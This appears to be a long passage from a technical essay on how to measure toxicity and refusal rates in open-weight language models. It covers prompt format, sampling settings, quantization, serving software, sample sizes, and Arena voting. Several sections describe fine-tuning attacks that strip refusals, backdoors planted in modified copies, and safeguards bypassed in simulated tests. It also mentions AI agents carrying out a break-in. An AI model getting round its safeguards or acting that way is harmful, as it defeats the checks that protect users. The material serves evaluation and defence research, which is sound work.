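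The chat format can also change the result. During chat training, special markers mark where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. If a tester leaves them out, a chat model may simply continue the text of a request, and may not refuse as it was trained to. Knowledge tests don't measure toxicity, but they show that format effects can be large and that no single format suits every model. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral 7B the same science questions in two common formats. It scored 50.1% when the software rated each possible answer separately, and 72.4% when the prompt listed the answers with letters. On an easier set of questions, the older model GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% in the first format and 26.5% in the second.

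A system prompt can change how readily a model refuses. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* gives 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, F the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

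d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means refusals better separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and a higher c means the model is more reluctant to refuse anything. Average c was 0.553 under prompts that stressed direct answers and 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusal, and it was lower under the refusal prompts for all 13 models. Average d′ changed less, with reported values between 2.25 and 2.46, and the direction of the change varied by model.

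If d′ stays at 2.35, that change in c raises refusals of harmful requests from about 73% to 81%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. A tester who counts every non-refusal of a harmful request as a violation would see the violation rate fall from about 27% to 19%. They might conclude that the model had become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, when it had mostly started refusing more requests of both kinds.

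Some developers recommend a system prompt for their models. *Mood Matters* (2026), a study of safety training, uses these prompts where they exist, so Tulu 3's prompt describes it as a "helpful and harmless" assistant, while Llama 3 gets no such description. This is a reasonable way to test what users get if they follow the developers' advice, but a poor way to compare the toxicity of the weights themselves.

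### Sampling and length

At each step a model gives every possible next token a raw score x, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ ∝ exp(xᵢ / T).

Suppose that at temperature T = 1, a model's next token is an insult 2% of the time and one harmless alternative otherwise. At T = 0.6, the chance of the insult falls to about 0.15%, and at T = 0, where the software always takes the likeliest token, it falls to zero. But if the insult had a 60% chance at T = 1, it would become certain at T = 0. Lowering the temperature can therefore raise or lower toxicity, depending on whether the likeliest tokens are toxic.

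Two other settings cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to p. With top-p at 0.9, the insult with a 2% chance could never appear. In *Mood Matters*, temperature ranges from 0.6 for Llama 3 to 1.0 for models without a recommended setting, and top-p ranges from 0.80 to 1.0. Any comparison between model families in that paper therefore also compares their settings.

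The measured effect of temperature on harmful output varies. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports more harmful output at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0 for Llama-based models, but no discernible difference for Mistral-based ones. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found the lowest rate of full compliance with harmful requests at the highest temperature, 1.0, possibly because the text was less coherent. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction for temperature, and have to run the model again to get results at a different setting.

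Individual answers vary more than is visible in the totals. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices) at each temperature. At a temperature of 1.0, the five labels were not all the same for 13% to 24% of the requests, depending on the model. Even at 0, they differed for 5% to 12%. Rounding in the hardware probably caused some of these changes, and the judge model caused others by giving the same text different labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label for a single answer matched the overall verdict from repeated runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at 1.0.

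Answer length affects the result because a longer answer has more chances to contain something toxic. The tests in earlier sections scored 10, 20 or 50 tokens, while *Mood Matters* allows 300. If every stretch of 20 tokens had an independent 1% chance of containing an insult, a 300-token answer would contain one 14% of the time. The scorer may also read only part of the answer, as with Perspective's limit of 501 characters.

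A detector that reads only the start of an answer can also miss refusals. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, began with a detector that looked for stock phrases in the first 200 characters. It found only 33% of the refusals that human labellers had identified. A corrected version, which read the whole answer and recognised curly apostrophes, found 80%. The labelled sample deliberately included known failures, so the gap is larger than it would usually be. Over all answers, the first detector flagged 91% as many refusals as the second. But the curly apostrophes came from one model family, so the error could still affect a ranking of models.

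### Precision and compression

Developers usually publish weights with 16 bits per number. Compression, or quantization, rounds them to 8 or 4 bits so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. The rounding slightly changes the score the model gives every possible next token. Most answers stay about the same, but a model that narrowly refused a request before compression may comply with it afterward.

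Abbas and his co-authors tested eight chat models, each with fewer than 2 billion parameters, on 520 harmful requests. Quantizing the models to NF4, a 4-bit format, raised harmful compliance from an estimated 28.0% to 30.6%. Refusals, as counted by the corrected phrase detector, changed more, falling by 4.7 percentage points. About 2.6 points of that fall came from new harmful answers, 1.0 from answers that were neither refusals nor harmful, and 1.1 from refusals the detector missed.

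The estimate of 2.6 points depends on 100 labelled answers and on the assumption that compression doesn't change how the automatic labels relate to human ones. If that relationship shifted by 2.6 points, the effect would disappear. Results also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Over-refusal barely changed overall, from 18.6% to 19.1%, but it rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5 0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

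Other 4-bit formats can reduce refusals far more than NF4 does. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared compressed copies of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. For Llama 3.2 1B, refusals fell by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ. Abbas and colleagues found a fall of only 0.4 points with NF4 for a model of the same name. The two studies used different scorers and software, which may explain part of the gap, but "4-bit" is still too vague a description for a test report.

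Checks of text quality did not reveal the damage. BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, rose by more than 8 points for both damaged copies of Llama. The milder formats Q5_K_M, Q6_K and Q8_0, which keep roughly 5 to 8 bits per weight, changed refusal rates by less than 3 points according to a judge model. The largest GPTQ change was also 51 points under that judge model instead of 68, and no people labelled the answers, so the direction of Kadadekar's result is more certain than its size.

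### Serving software and hosting providers

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In 16-bit arithmetic, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 still gives 2,048. Adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Serving software processes several prompts together in a batch, and the batch's size and shape can change the order in which the software adds numbers. Usually the difference is too small to matter, but sometimes it changes which token scores highest, and everything after that token can differ.

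Abbas and colleagues measured this by shuffling the prompts and generating the answers again, always taking the most likely token. With 16-bit weights, 92% of the answers from SmolLM2 1.7B were identical in both orders, but only 4% were with LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit method. This happened because LLM.int8() also rounds the model's intermediate values to 8 bits, which can turn tiny differences into different words. NF4 leaves those values at 16 bits, and its answers hardly depended on the batch.

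Of the 520 labels for SmolLM2 at 8 bits, 35 changed with the order of the prompts. Fifteen changed in one direction and 20 in the other, so the total changed by only five. A tester can still report an overall rate from this set-up, but would need to run a particular request in several batches before claiming that compression made the model comply with it.

The choice of serving program also adds variation. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), the developers of the Salamandra language models avoided vLLM, a widely used program for fast generation, after hearing that it could alter benchmark scores and confirming this themselves. They also published their random seed and the versions of their main software libraries, which anyone repeating the test would need.

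A tester who uses a hosting provider may not know any of these settings. The provider chooses the software and may compress the weights or add a filter. Batzner and colleagues warn that the same weights can give different results through different providers, yet the platform is missing from 98% of the individual results they collected. This makes it hard to say how much the choice of provider affects toxicity rates.

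Faults in how a model is served can distort its test scores. When they reran tests from HELM on their own machines, they found that the official answers from a model called Pythia on one reasoning test were empty, while their own copy wrote text. Empty answers scored zero on that test, but a toxicity test would count them as harmless, so a broken service could earn a perfect score. Anyone with the weights can catch this by running a few hundred of the same prompts locally and comparing the answers.

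### Testing the model or the deployed system

A filter changes the measured rate of toxic output even though the model stays the same. Casper and colleagues note that users can switch off a filter that comes with open weights. One tester may therefore run the published package with the filter on while another loads only the weights, and both may report a rate under the model's name. MLCommons avoided this confusion by grading Ministral 8B separately with and without output moderation.

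Where a filter exists, reports should give violation rates for both the weights alone and the whole system. People can use the first to see what to expect if they leave the filter out, and a company can use the second to see what its customers would encounter. Testers also need a rule for counting blocked answers in the system's rate. Suppose a model complies with 500 of 1,000 harmful requests and the filter blocks 400 of those answers. The violation rate is 10% if blocked answers count as safe, but 16.7% if the tester drops them and divides the remaining 100 violations by 600.

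### The run record

A run record lists everything that another person would need to repeat the test:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | Source, revision and checksum; base or chat model |
| Prompt format | Chat format, system prompt and any examples, in full |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p, top-k, seeds and number of answers per prompt |
| Length | Token limit, stopping rule and the part of the answer scored |
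| Precision | Exact compression method and file, not just the number of bits |
| Software | Program and library versions, batch size and hardware |
| Host | Provider and date, or "run locally" |
| Filters | On or off, with version and threshold, and how blocked answers count |
| Test | Benchmark version and the exact prompts used |
| Scorer | Version, threshold and full judge prompt; date of scoring |
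| Results | Every answer and label, including empty and invalid ones |

The judge prompt is easy to leave out, but it may matter more than anything else in the table. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares 12 versions of a judge prompt and finds that rewording alone can change the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 20.1 percentage points. Publishing the model's answers lets later researchers rescore them.

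Software can record much of this automatically. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, maintains lm-evaluation-harness, a free program that runs many benchmarks on many models. Each task is defined by a configuration file, which includes the wording of the prompt and a version number. The program prints the version number next to the score, and the maintainers raise it when a change would affect results. Biderman and colleagues recommend publishing the evaluation code or, failing that, the full prompts and settings. For a test run with their program, the configuration file and the program's version cover most of this. The program can also save every answer.

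A benchmark's name isn't enough to repeat a test, because scores also depend on the evaluation software and its version. Llama 65B, from the first Llama family, has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU because of differences in the evaluation software. Using a fixed version makes results repeatable, but developers can also tailor models to it. Biderman and colleagues describe developers who trained models to suit the separators that particular versions of the software placed between parts of a prompt.

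Batzner and colleagues have also built a shared format for results from different programs. It has separate sections for the source of a result, the model, the settings and the scores, with an optional file for individual answers. It records whether a lower score is better, so that no one mistakes a high toxicity rate for a success. Converters translate results into this format from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect AI, a program from the UK AI Security Institute.

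The format accepts incomplete records because most existing results would otherwise be excluded. By May 2026 the collection covered more than 22,000 models, but only 23% of records, averaged over the 31 source formats, gave a temperature. Readers can at least see that the setting is missing, whereas a leaderboard would show only a score. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to add a score, with a link to the full record, to a model's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. People choosing a model to download could then check the settings behind its score.

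### How many prompts a test needs

Even with identical settings, a different set of prompts would give a slightly different rate. If a model writes toxic text for a share p of n independent prompts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For 1,000 prompts and a rate of 2%, this gives

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.009,

or 0.9 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3%. The formula fails when a test finds no toxic answers, because the margin comes out as zero. A useful rule for that case is to divide 3 by the number of prompts, so a clean result on 1,000 prompts is still compatible with a true rate of 0.3%.

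Comparing two models takes more data. The usual target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. If each model gets its own random sample of prompts, the number needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

To separate 2% from 3%, this gives

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800.

With 1,000 prompts per model, a test has only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference, so a result of "no significant difference" is very weak evidence that the models don't differ.

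Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. The comparison then depends only on the prompts where the two models' labels differ. Suppose that 1.5% of prompts lead both models to produce toxic text, another 0.5% only the first, and another 1.5% only the second. The rates are still 2% and 3%, but about 1,600 shared prompts are enough to tell the models apart. Abbas and colleagues used paired tests like this to compare each compressed model with its original.

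Repeated answers to one prompt don't count as separate evidence in the same way, because toxic answers tend to cluster on certain prompts. Let k be the number of answers per prompt and ρ the correlation between the labels of two answers to the same prompt. The answers are then worth about

nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 prompts, 25 answers each and ρ = 0.3, the 25,000 answers are worth about 3,000. At a rate of 2%, the margin is about 0.5 points, while a tester who treated all 25,000 as independent would report 0.2. If every prompt always got the same label, ρ would be 1 and the extra 24,000 answers would add nothing.

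Biderman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a test result: how much it would change if the model answered the same questions again, and how much it would change with new questions of the same type. The standard errors that lm-evaluation-harness prints by default estimate the second. Repeating a run with new seeds measures only the first, so five nearly identical results don't show that the rate would hold for other prompts.

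A tester who can collect 25,000 answers to estimate an ordinary violation rate should therefore use as many different prompts as possible. Repeating prompts is worthwhile when the question is about individual prompts, such as how often at least one of 25 suggestions will be toxic.

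## Testing models whose weights have been changed

Many people run a modified copy of an open-weight model, not the file identified in a tester's run record. Anyone can train the model further, merge it with another model or compress it, then share the result under a new name. A toxicity score for the original file doesn't carry over to these copies, because each change can weaken the refusals that kept the score low.

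Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on one test with long written answers about biological threats because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a private copy to comply and to get better at biology, and that copy scored above human experts.

### How copies lose their refusals

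The most common change is further training, or fine-tuning, on harmless data. A hospital might train a chat model on discharge letters, or a shop on old customer emails. Neither intends to make the model less safe, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on harmless data brought out harmful behaviour. A likely reason is that such data contains thousands of answered requests and hardly any refusals, so training pushes the model towards answering everything.

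Other people remove refusals on purpose. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of shared text models that people have trained not to refuse requests, and to some trained specifically for malicious tasks. The UK AI Security Institute warns that removing refusals can be quick and cheap. Not everyone who downloads such a model means harm. A novelist, for example, may want one that will write a violent scene.

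Merging and compression can make a model refuse less often without new training data. Merging usually averages the weights of related models, so it may combine a model that refuses with one that doesn't. In Kadadekar's tests, compression cut one small Llama model's refusal rate by more than 60 percentage points.

A copy may also go through several of these changes, with one person training it, another merging it, and a third compressing the result. Casper and colleagues warn that anyone in such a chain can add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. An ordinary toxicity test would miss the backdoor unless one of its prompts happened to contain the trigger.

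### What developers report

Casper and colleagues checked whether developers test for any of this. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose model in 2025. For each one, they read the technical report on its most downloaded model, such as Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 or Gemma 3, and looked for five safeguards:

| Safeguard | Reports that mention it |
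|---|---|
| Filtering the training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist modification | 0 |
| Testing modified copies | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing in stages, with limited access first | 0 |
| Tracing copies after release | 0 |

Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published adversarial fine-tuning tests conducted before release. They acknowledge that other developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

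OpenAI ran those tests because other developers had mostly reported how often the released model refused unsafe prompts, but a determined attacker would change the model first. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Further training reduced refusals of unsafe prompts to close to 0% without lowering the model's scores on general tests. The team then trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

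OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports tests of whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, OpenAI's term for a level that significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI concluded that an attacker could not. Overall, the modified copies did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, although the copy modified for biology beat o3 by one point on one test.

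The other question was whether releasing gpt-oss would advance what open models could already do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared their modified copies with unmodified rivals, so they probably overestimated any lead gpt-oss had. Overestimating it is the safer error when deciding whether to release a model.

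These results don't show that later models are safe. CAISI, NIST's AI centre, found that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The gpt-oss tests also focused on dangerous knowledge and skills, so they are little help in predicting how often an altered copy would insult people.

At least one developer has since tried a staged release. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. The delay alone doesn't show that Z.ai tested modified copies, though two weeks is long enough to do so. After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work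 for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests.

### Claimed and confirmed resistance

Some researchers try to build models whose refusals survive further training. Their papers often report that these defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. But Casper and colleagues find that even the best defences last only several hundred training steps when other teams attack them.

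Part of this gap may come from the units, because one training step usually processes a batch of examples. With 32 examples per batch, 10,000 examples take about 313 steps, so a claim of 10,000 examples and a confirmed 300 steps could describe roughly the same resistance. But units can't explain the whole gap, because outside teams have undone many safety methods within dozens of steps. At the same batch size, 50 steps cover only 1,600 examples.

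Researchers have not agreed on a unit, and each candidate has a drawback:

| Unit | What it measures | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | How much harmful text an attacker needs | Some examples have far more effect than others |
| Steps | The length of the training run | Depends on the batch size and on how far each step moves the weights |
| Compute | The work the hardware does | The same run takes about ten times the compute on a model ten times larger, so large models look better protected |
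| Money | What an attacker has to pay | Prices change, and it is easy to leave out the cost of skill and data |

An attack's cost in dollars is probably the best measure of whether a defence would stop anyone. Casper and colleagues point out that a model that resists thousands of training steps may still fall to an attack that takes minutes and costs tens of dollars. OpenAI assumed a budget at least 10,000 times larger, but that budget also covered adding new skills in biology and hacking, which costs far more than removing refusals. A budget therefore means little unless the report also states the attacker's goal.

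Testers could avoid most of the dispute by publishing the number of steps, the amount of text and the hardware hours for each run, so that readers can convert between units. They have good reason to withhold some details, because a full description of a successful attack would help attackers. Wallace and colleagues only outlined their methods and kept the modified weights private. But publishing totals for text and hardware time would reveal much less than publishing the training data.

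### What a comparable test would report

Casper and colleagues found no standard procedure for testing modified models, and said that results from the existing toolkits could depend heavily on the training settings a tester chose. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is now the closest thing to a common protocol. It tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences, under two kinds of harmless training and seven kinds of attack. For each combination of model and change, the software tried 40 sets of settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lost no more than 10% of the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

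An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. After the most effective attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74. The chat version of Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after attacks. In a smaller trial, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter as their 8-billion-parameter counterparts.

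The limit on lost capability matters because an attack can damage the model. Without that limit, the search produced a copy of Qwen3-8B whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a copy might comply with every request but give useless instructions. The limit is less appropriate for toxic language, since a model that has lost most of its knowledge of chemistry can still produce insults. A toxicity test should therefore report results with and without the limit.

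The worst case can be written as a function of the budget b:

R(b) = the highest violation rate of any copy m with cost(m) ≤ b and loss(m) ≤ c,

where loss(m) is the capability lost through the change and c is the largest loss the test allows. A larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does, so the true curve never falls as b grows. Testers can try only some of the possible changes and may miss the worst one, which makes the measured curve too low. Choosing the highest of many noisy results has the opposite effect. If 40 copies had the same true rate and each measurement had an independent standard error of 2 percentage points, the highest result would be about 4 points too high on average. Testing the chosen copy again on new prompts would remove that second error.

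Testing a defence at only one attack strength can be very misleading. One defence cut Qwen3-8B's score after a deliberately weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but every defended model in the same experiment scored at least 0.82 after a full-strength attack. Reporting only the first result would suggest nearly complete protection, while the second alone would hide that the defence stops weak attacks.

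A comparable test would report the violation rate as released, after harmless training and at several attack budgets. Here are invented results for two models:

| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 2% | 6% |
| After harmless training (median of 20 runs) | 15% | 7% |
| After an attack costing up to $10 | 60% | 20% |
| After an attack costing up to $1,000 | 90% | 88% |

Model A is the better choice for a company that will run the model unchanged, and model B is better for a company that plans to train the model on its own documents. Someone willing to spend $1,000 could defeat the safeguards in either one.

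The harmless-training row should describe ordinary runs. TamperBench's 0.35 for Llama 3 comes from the most harmful of the 40 settings for each kind of harmless training. A company wouldn't choose its settings that way, so 0.35 is closer to an unlucky result than to a typical one. The company could better judge what to expect from the median and spread of a set of ordinary runs.

The StrongREJECT scores may also be inaccurate. Hossain and colleagues chose this judge for its close agreement with human labels, but in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people judged only 22% of the answers it had flagged to be harmful. A search for the highest score may also favour copies whose answers the judge scores too high. However, scores on three other safety tests tended to rise with StrongREJECT scores, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.71. The evidence that attacks make these models more harmful is therefore stronger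 than the evidence for any exact score.

Reports on a defence should include how much it reduces the model's capabilities before any attack. One defended Llama model had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's, but it got only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. About 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

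### Why filtering works better for knowledge than for toxicity

Developers can also leave dangerous text out of the training data, so that the model never learns what an attacker would want to bring back. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), cited by Casper and colleagues, filtered out text related to biological threats. This left their models with much less knowledge of the subject and made them resistant to thousands of steps of further training. The filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

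Casper and colleagues conclude from two other 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that filtering hasn't given the same lasting protection against toxicity. They also list the Maini study among the successes of filtering, which would make sense if a filter can make the released model safer without the improvement lasting.

The difference probably depends partly on how widely the unwanted text is spread. Suppose a fact appears in n documents and a filter catches each one with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that the model never sees the fact is

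qⁿ.

If a technical detail appears in 20 documents and a filter catches 99% of such documents, the chance of removing every instance is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Common insults appear in millions of documents, so the chance for them is practically zero. Many of those documents are novels, news reports or court records that quote abuse for good reasons, and a developer who deleted them all would lose a lot of useful text.

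An attacker can also restore toxicity more easily than missing scientific knowledge, because the model can already produce toxic words and the attacker only has to make it produce them more often.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is only weak evidence against filtering training data. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half. After training to remove refusals, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability that was trained without this cut. If OpenAI dropped documents at random, a fact that appeared in 20 documents had about a one-in-a-million chance of disappearing (0.5²⁰). Halving the data is therefore a poor test of filters that remove nearly everything on a topic.

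Filtering training data is less effective when the model can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats if the prompt included a textbook or scientific paper with the answer. Testers should therefore give a filtered model a search tool as well as train it further.

### GLM-5.2 as released

Testing modified copies adds little if the released model doesn't refuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on an evaluation of GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a nonprofit. SaferAI gave the model offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could be used for good or harm, and it refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

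The contrast in refusals is striking, but the news report doesn't give the number of tasks. If there were only 30, zero refusals would be consistent with a true refusal rate of up to about 10%. Tasks on a capability test can also resemble legitimate security work, so a model might accept them and still refuse a request with an obvious criminal purpose. None of the reported tasks tested for toxic language, so the results don't show whether GLM-5.2 produces it.

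A model that accepts a task may still fail at it. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model solved none of the long simulated attacks, although it often completed the early stages. SaferAI, by contrast, could not measure Claude's hacking ability because of its refusals. Testers therefore need to measure refusal and success separately.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with prompts designed to bypass them, but this doesn't test the effect of changing the weights. The model may have refused few hacking and biology tasks like SaferAI's to begin with.

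Models that accept hacking-related tasks can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, and a model that refused all such work would have been little use. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, comparing a ransomware gang that changes tactics within a week with a hospital that can't.

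### Worst case or typical use

Wallace and colleagues' objection to testing only the released model is convincing when the concern is help with weapons, because a single group with a capable modified copy could cause great harm. The worst case also differs between models, because some contain much more knowledge than others and an attacker may be unable to supply what is missing.

Worst-case tests are much less informative for toxicity, because nearly every model would do similarly badly. TamperBench shows this for harmful requests, where the ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all scored between 0.86 and 0.90 after the most effective attack. Someone choosing a model for a school would learn more from its toxicity rate as released and, if the school plans to train it, its rate after harmless training.

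How much weight to give the released version also depends on how many people use it. Many probably do run the original or a compressed copy, but Casper and colleagues note that nobody can reliably track how people use open-weight models. Testing a sample of the copies on Hugging Face would help, provided the sample takes downloads into account. Here is an invented family of models, with violation rates measured on harmful requests:

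| Copy | Share of files | Share of downloads | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 60% | 3% |
| Compressed | 40% | 30% | 5% |
| Further trained | 50% | 8% | 12% |
| Refusals removed | 9% | 2% | 90% |

The average violation rate is about 16% if every file counts equally, but about 6% if files are weighted by downloads. The weighted average better describes what users have, but it is based on the assumption that all users send the same number of harmful requests. Under that assumption, copies without refusals make up 2% of downloads but produce about 30% of the harmful answers. If the people who download them send five times as many harmful requests as other users, their share rises to about 68%. Download counts are an imperfect guide to use, because one download can serve thousands of people or none.

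A sample like this doesn't have to be large to reveal a common problem. If 5% of copies have lost their refusals, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Estimating the share precisely, or finding rare copies with serious faults, would take a much larger sample.

Identifying which files belong to the family is harder. Casper and colleagues estimate that working out how models are related from their weights alone would take millions of pairwise comparisons, and current methods can't handle merged models with several parents. Testers could start with copies whose pages name the original model, but they would miss copies whose makers hide their origin, and those may be the most likely to lack refusals.

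## Collecting human judgments from live conversations

Download counts show which copies of a model people choose, but not what those copies write or how users react. Learning that requires collecting live conversations, preferably with judgments from the users themselves. Users can rate, vote on or correct answers, or try to provoke bad ones. They can also donate their conversations for others to judge.

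### Thumbs up or down

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, describe a browser extension for donating chats to open research. A banner at the top of the page shows that the extension is recording, and users can pause the recording. They can give a thumbs up or down to a whole conversation or, on one type of chat page, to each answer. The extension stores the text, the rating, the time, a random user ID and the page's web address. Users may add their age, country and gender.

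The extension keeps each conversation on the user's computer for 24 hours so the user can delete it, then uploads it for public release. A program on the server removes names, addresses and phone numbers, but the developers warn users not to count on full anonymity. Users can ask for a conversation to be removed after release, but someone may already have saved a copy.

In a trial of the ShareLM extension with ten people, half said they had used its window to rate or delete conversations. The ShareLM collection contains more than 2.3 million conversations, but most come from older datasets, and the developers acknowledge that the extension has few users.

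The main bias in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings comes from who chooses to give them. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are toxic, and users rate 10% of the toxic answers but only 1% of the others. Even if every rating is correct, about 34% of the ratings will be thumbs down, nearly seven times the true rate of toxic answers. A thumbs down also doesn't record the user's reason, which could be that the model wrote an insult or that it refused to write one.

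### Votes between two answers

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names after the vote, and only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking.

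An early public release contains 33,000 conversations with votes from 13,383 people, according to *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). In 2026 Arena reported more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or about one vote for every nine conversations. The ratio is low partly because one mode of the site has no voting.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates strength from wins and losses while allowing for the strength of the opponents. On the scale Arena uses, the chance that model A beats model B is

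P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. In mid-November 2026, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology site, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,526 points. Gemini 4 Argon had 1,522, so the leader would be expected to win only 50.6% of votes between them. GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model, was in 28th place with 1,482 points, yet it would still be expected to win about 44% of votes against the leader. Ranks make the differences look larger than they are.

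A vote for the better answer is also a poor measure of toxicity. Someone who asks for a cruel joke may prefer the model that writes the cruellest one. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that users tend to praise models for answering improper requests. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that developers may fit their models to the formats and subjects popular on Arena.

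PRISM, a research dataset from 2024, recorded more about the people voting. It has 8,011 conversations from 1,500 paid participants, who gave informed consent and filled in a survey about themselves. According to Don-Yehiya and colleagues, they were born in 75 countries and talked to 21 open and closed models. They scored answers from 1 to 100, which shows how much better one answer was and whether both were bad. But the researchers asked for most conversations to be about values or controversial subjects, so the dataset is of little use for estimating how often such subjects come up in ordinary use.

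### The dispute over Arena's ranking

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million Arena votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They argue that Arena favoured a few large companies, mostly with closed models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had entered its own open-weight models and noticed that Arena rarely showed one of them.

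Their first objection is that companies could privately test several unnamed versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and each score had a standard error of 9 points, the best score would have been about 18 points too high on average by chance alone.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (LMArena was the site's name at the time) estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that it disappears as new votes come in. It rejects an estimate of 100 points or more because that came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. The operators' estimate is more plausible for the effect of noise alone. It is also fair for a company to choose the best of several versions that really differ, as long as it then releases the version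 it tested.

Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was a customised model optimised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). When Arena tested the version people could download, it did much worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*. People choosing an open-weight model therefore could not rely on the customised model's score.

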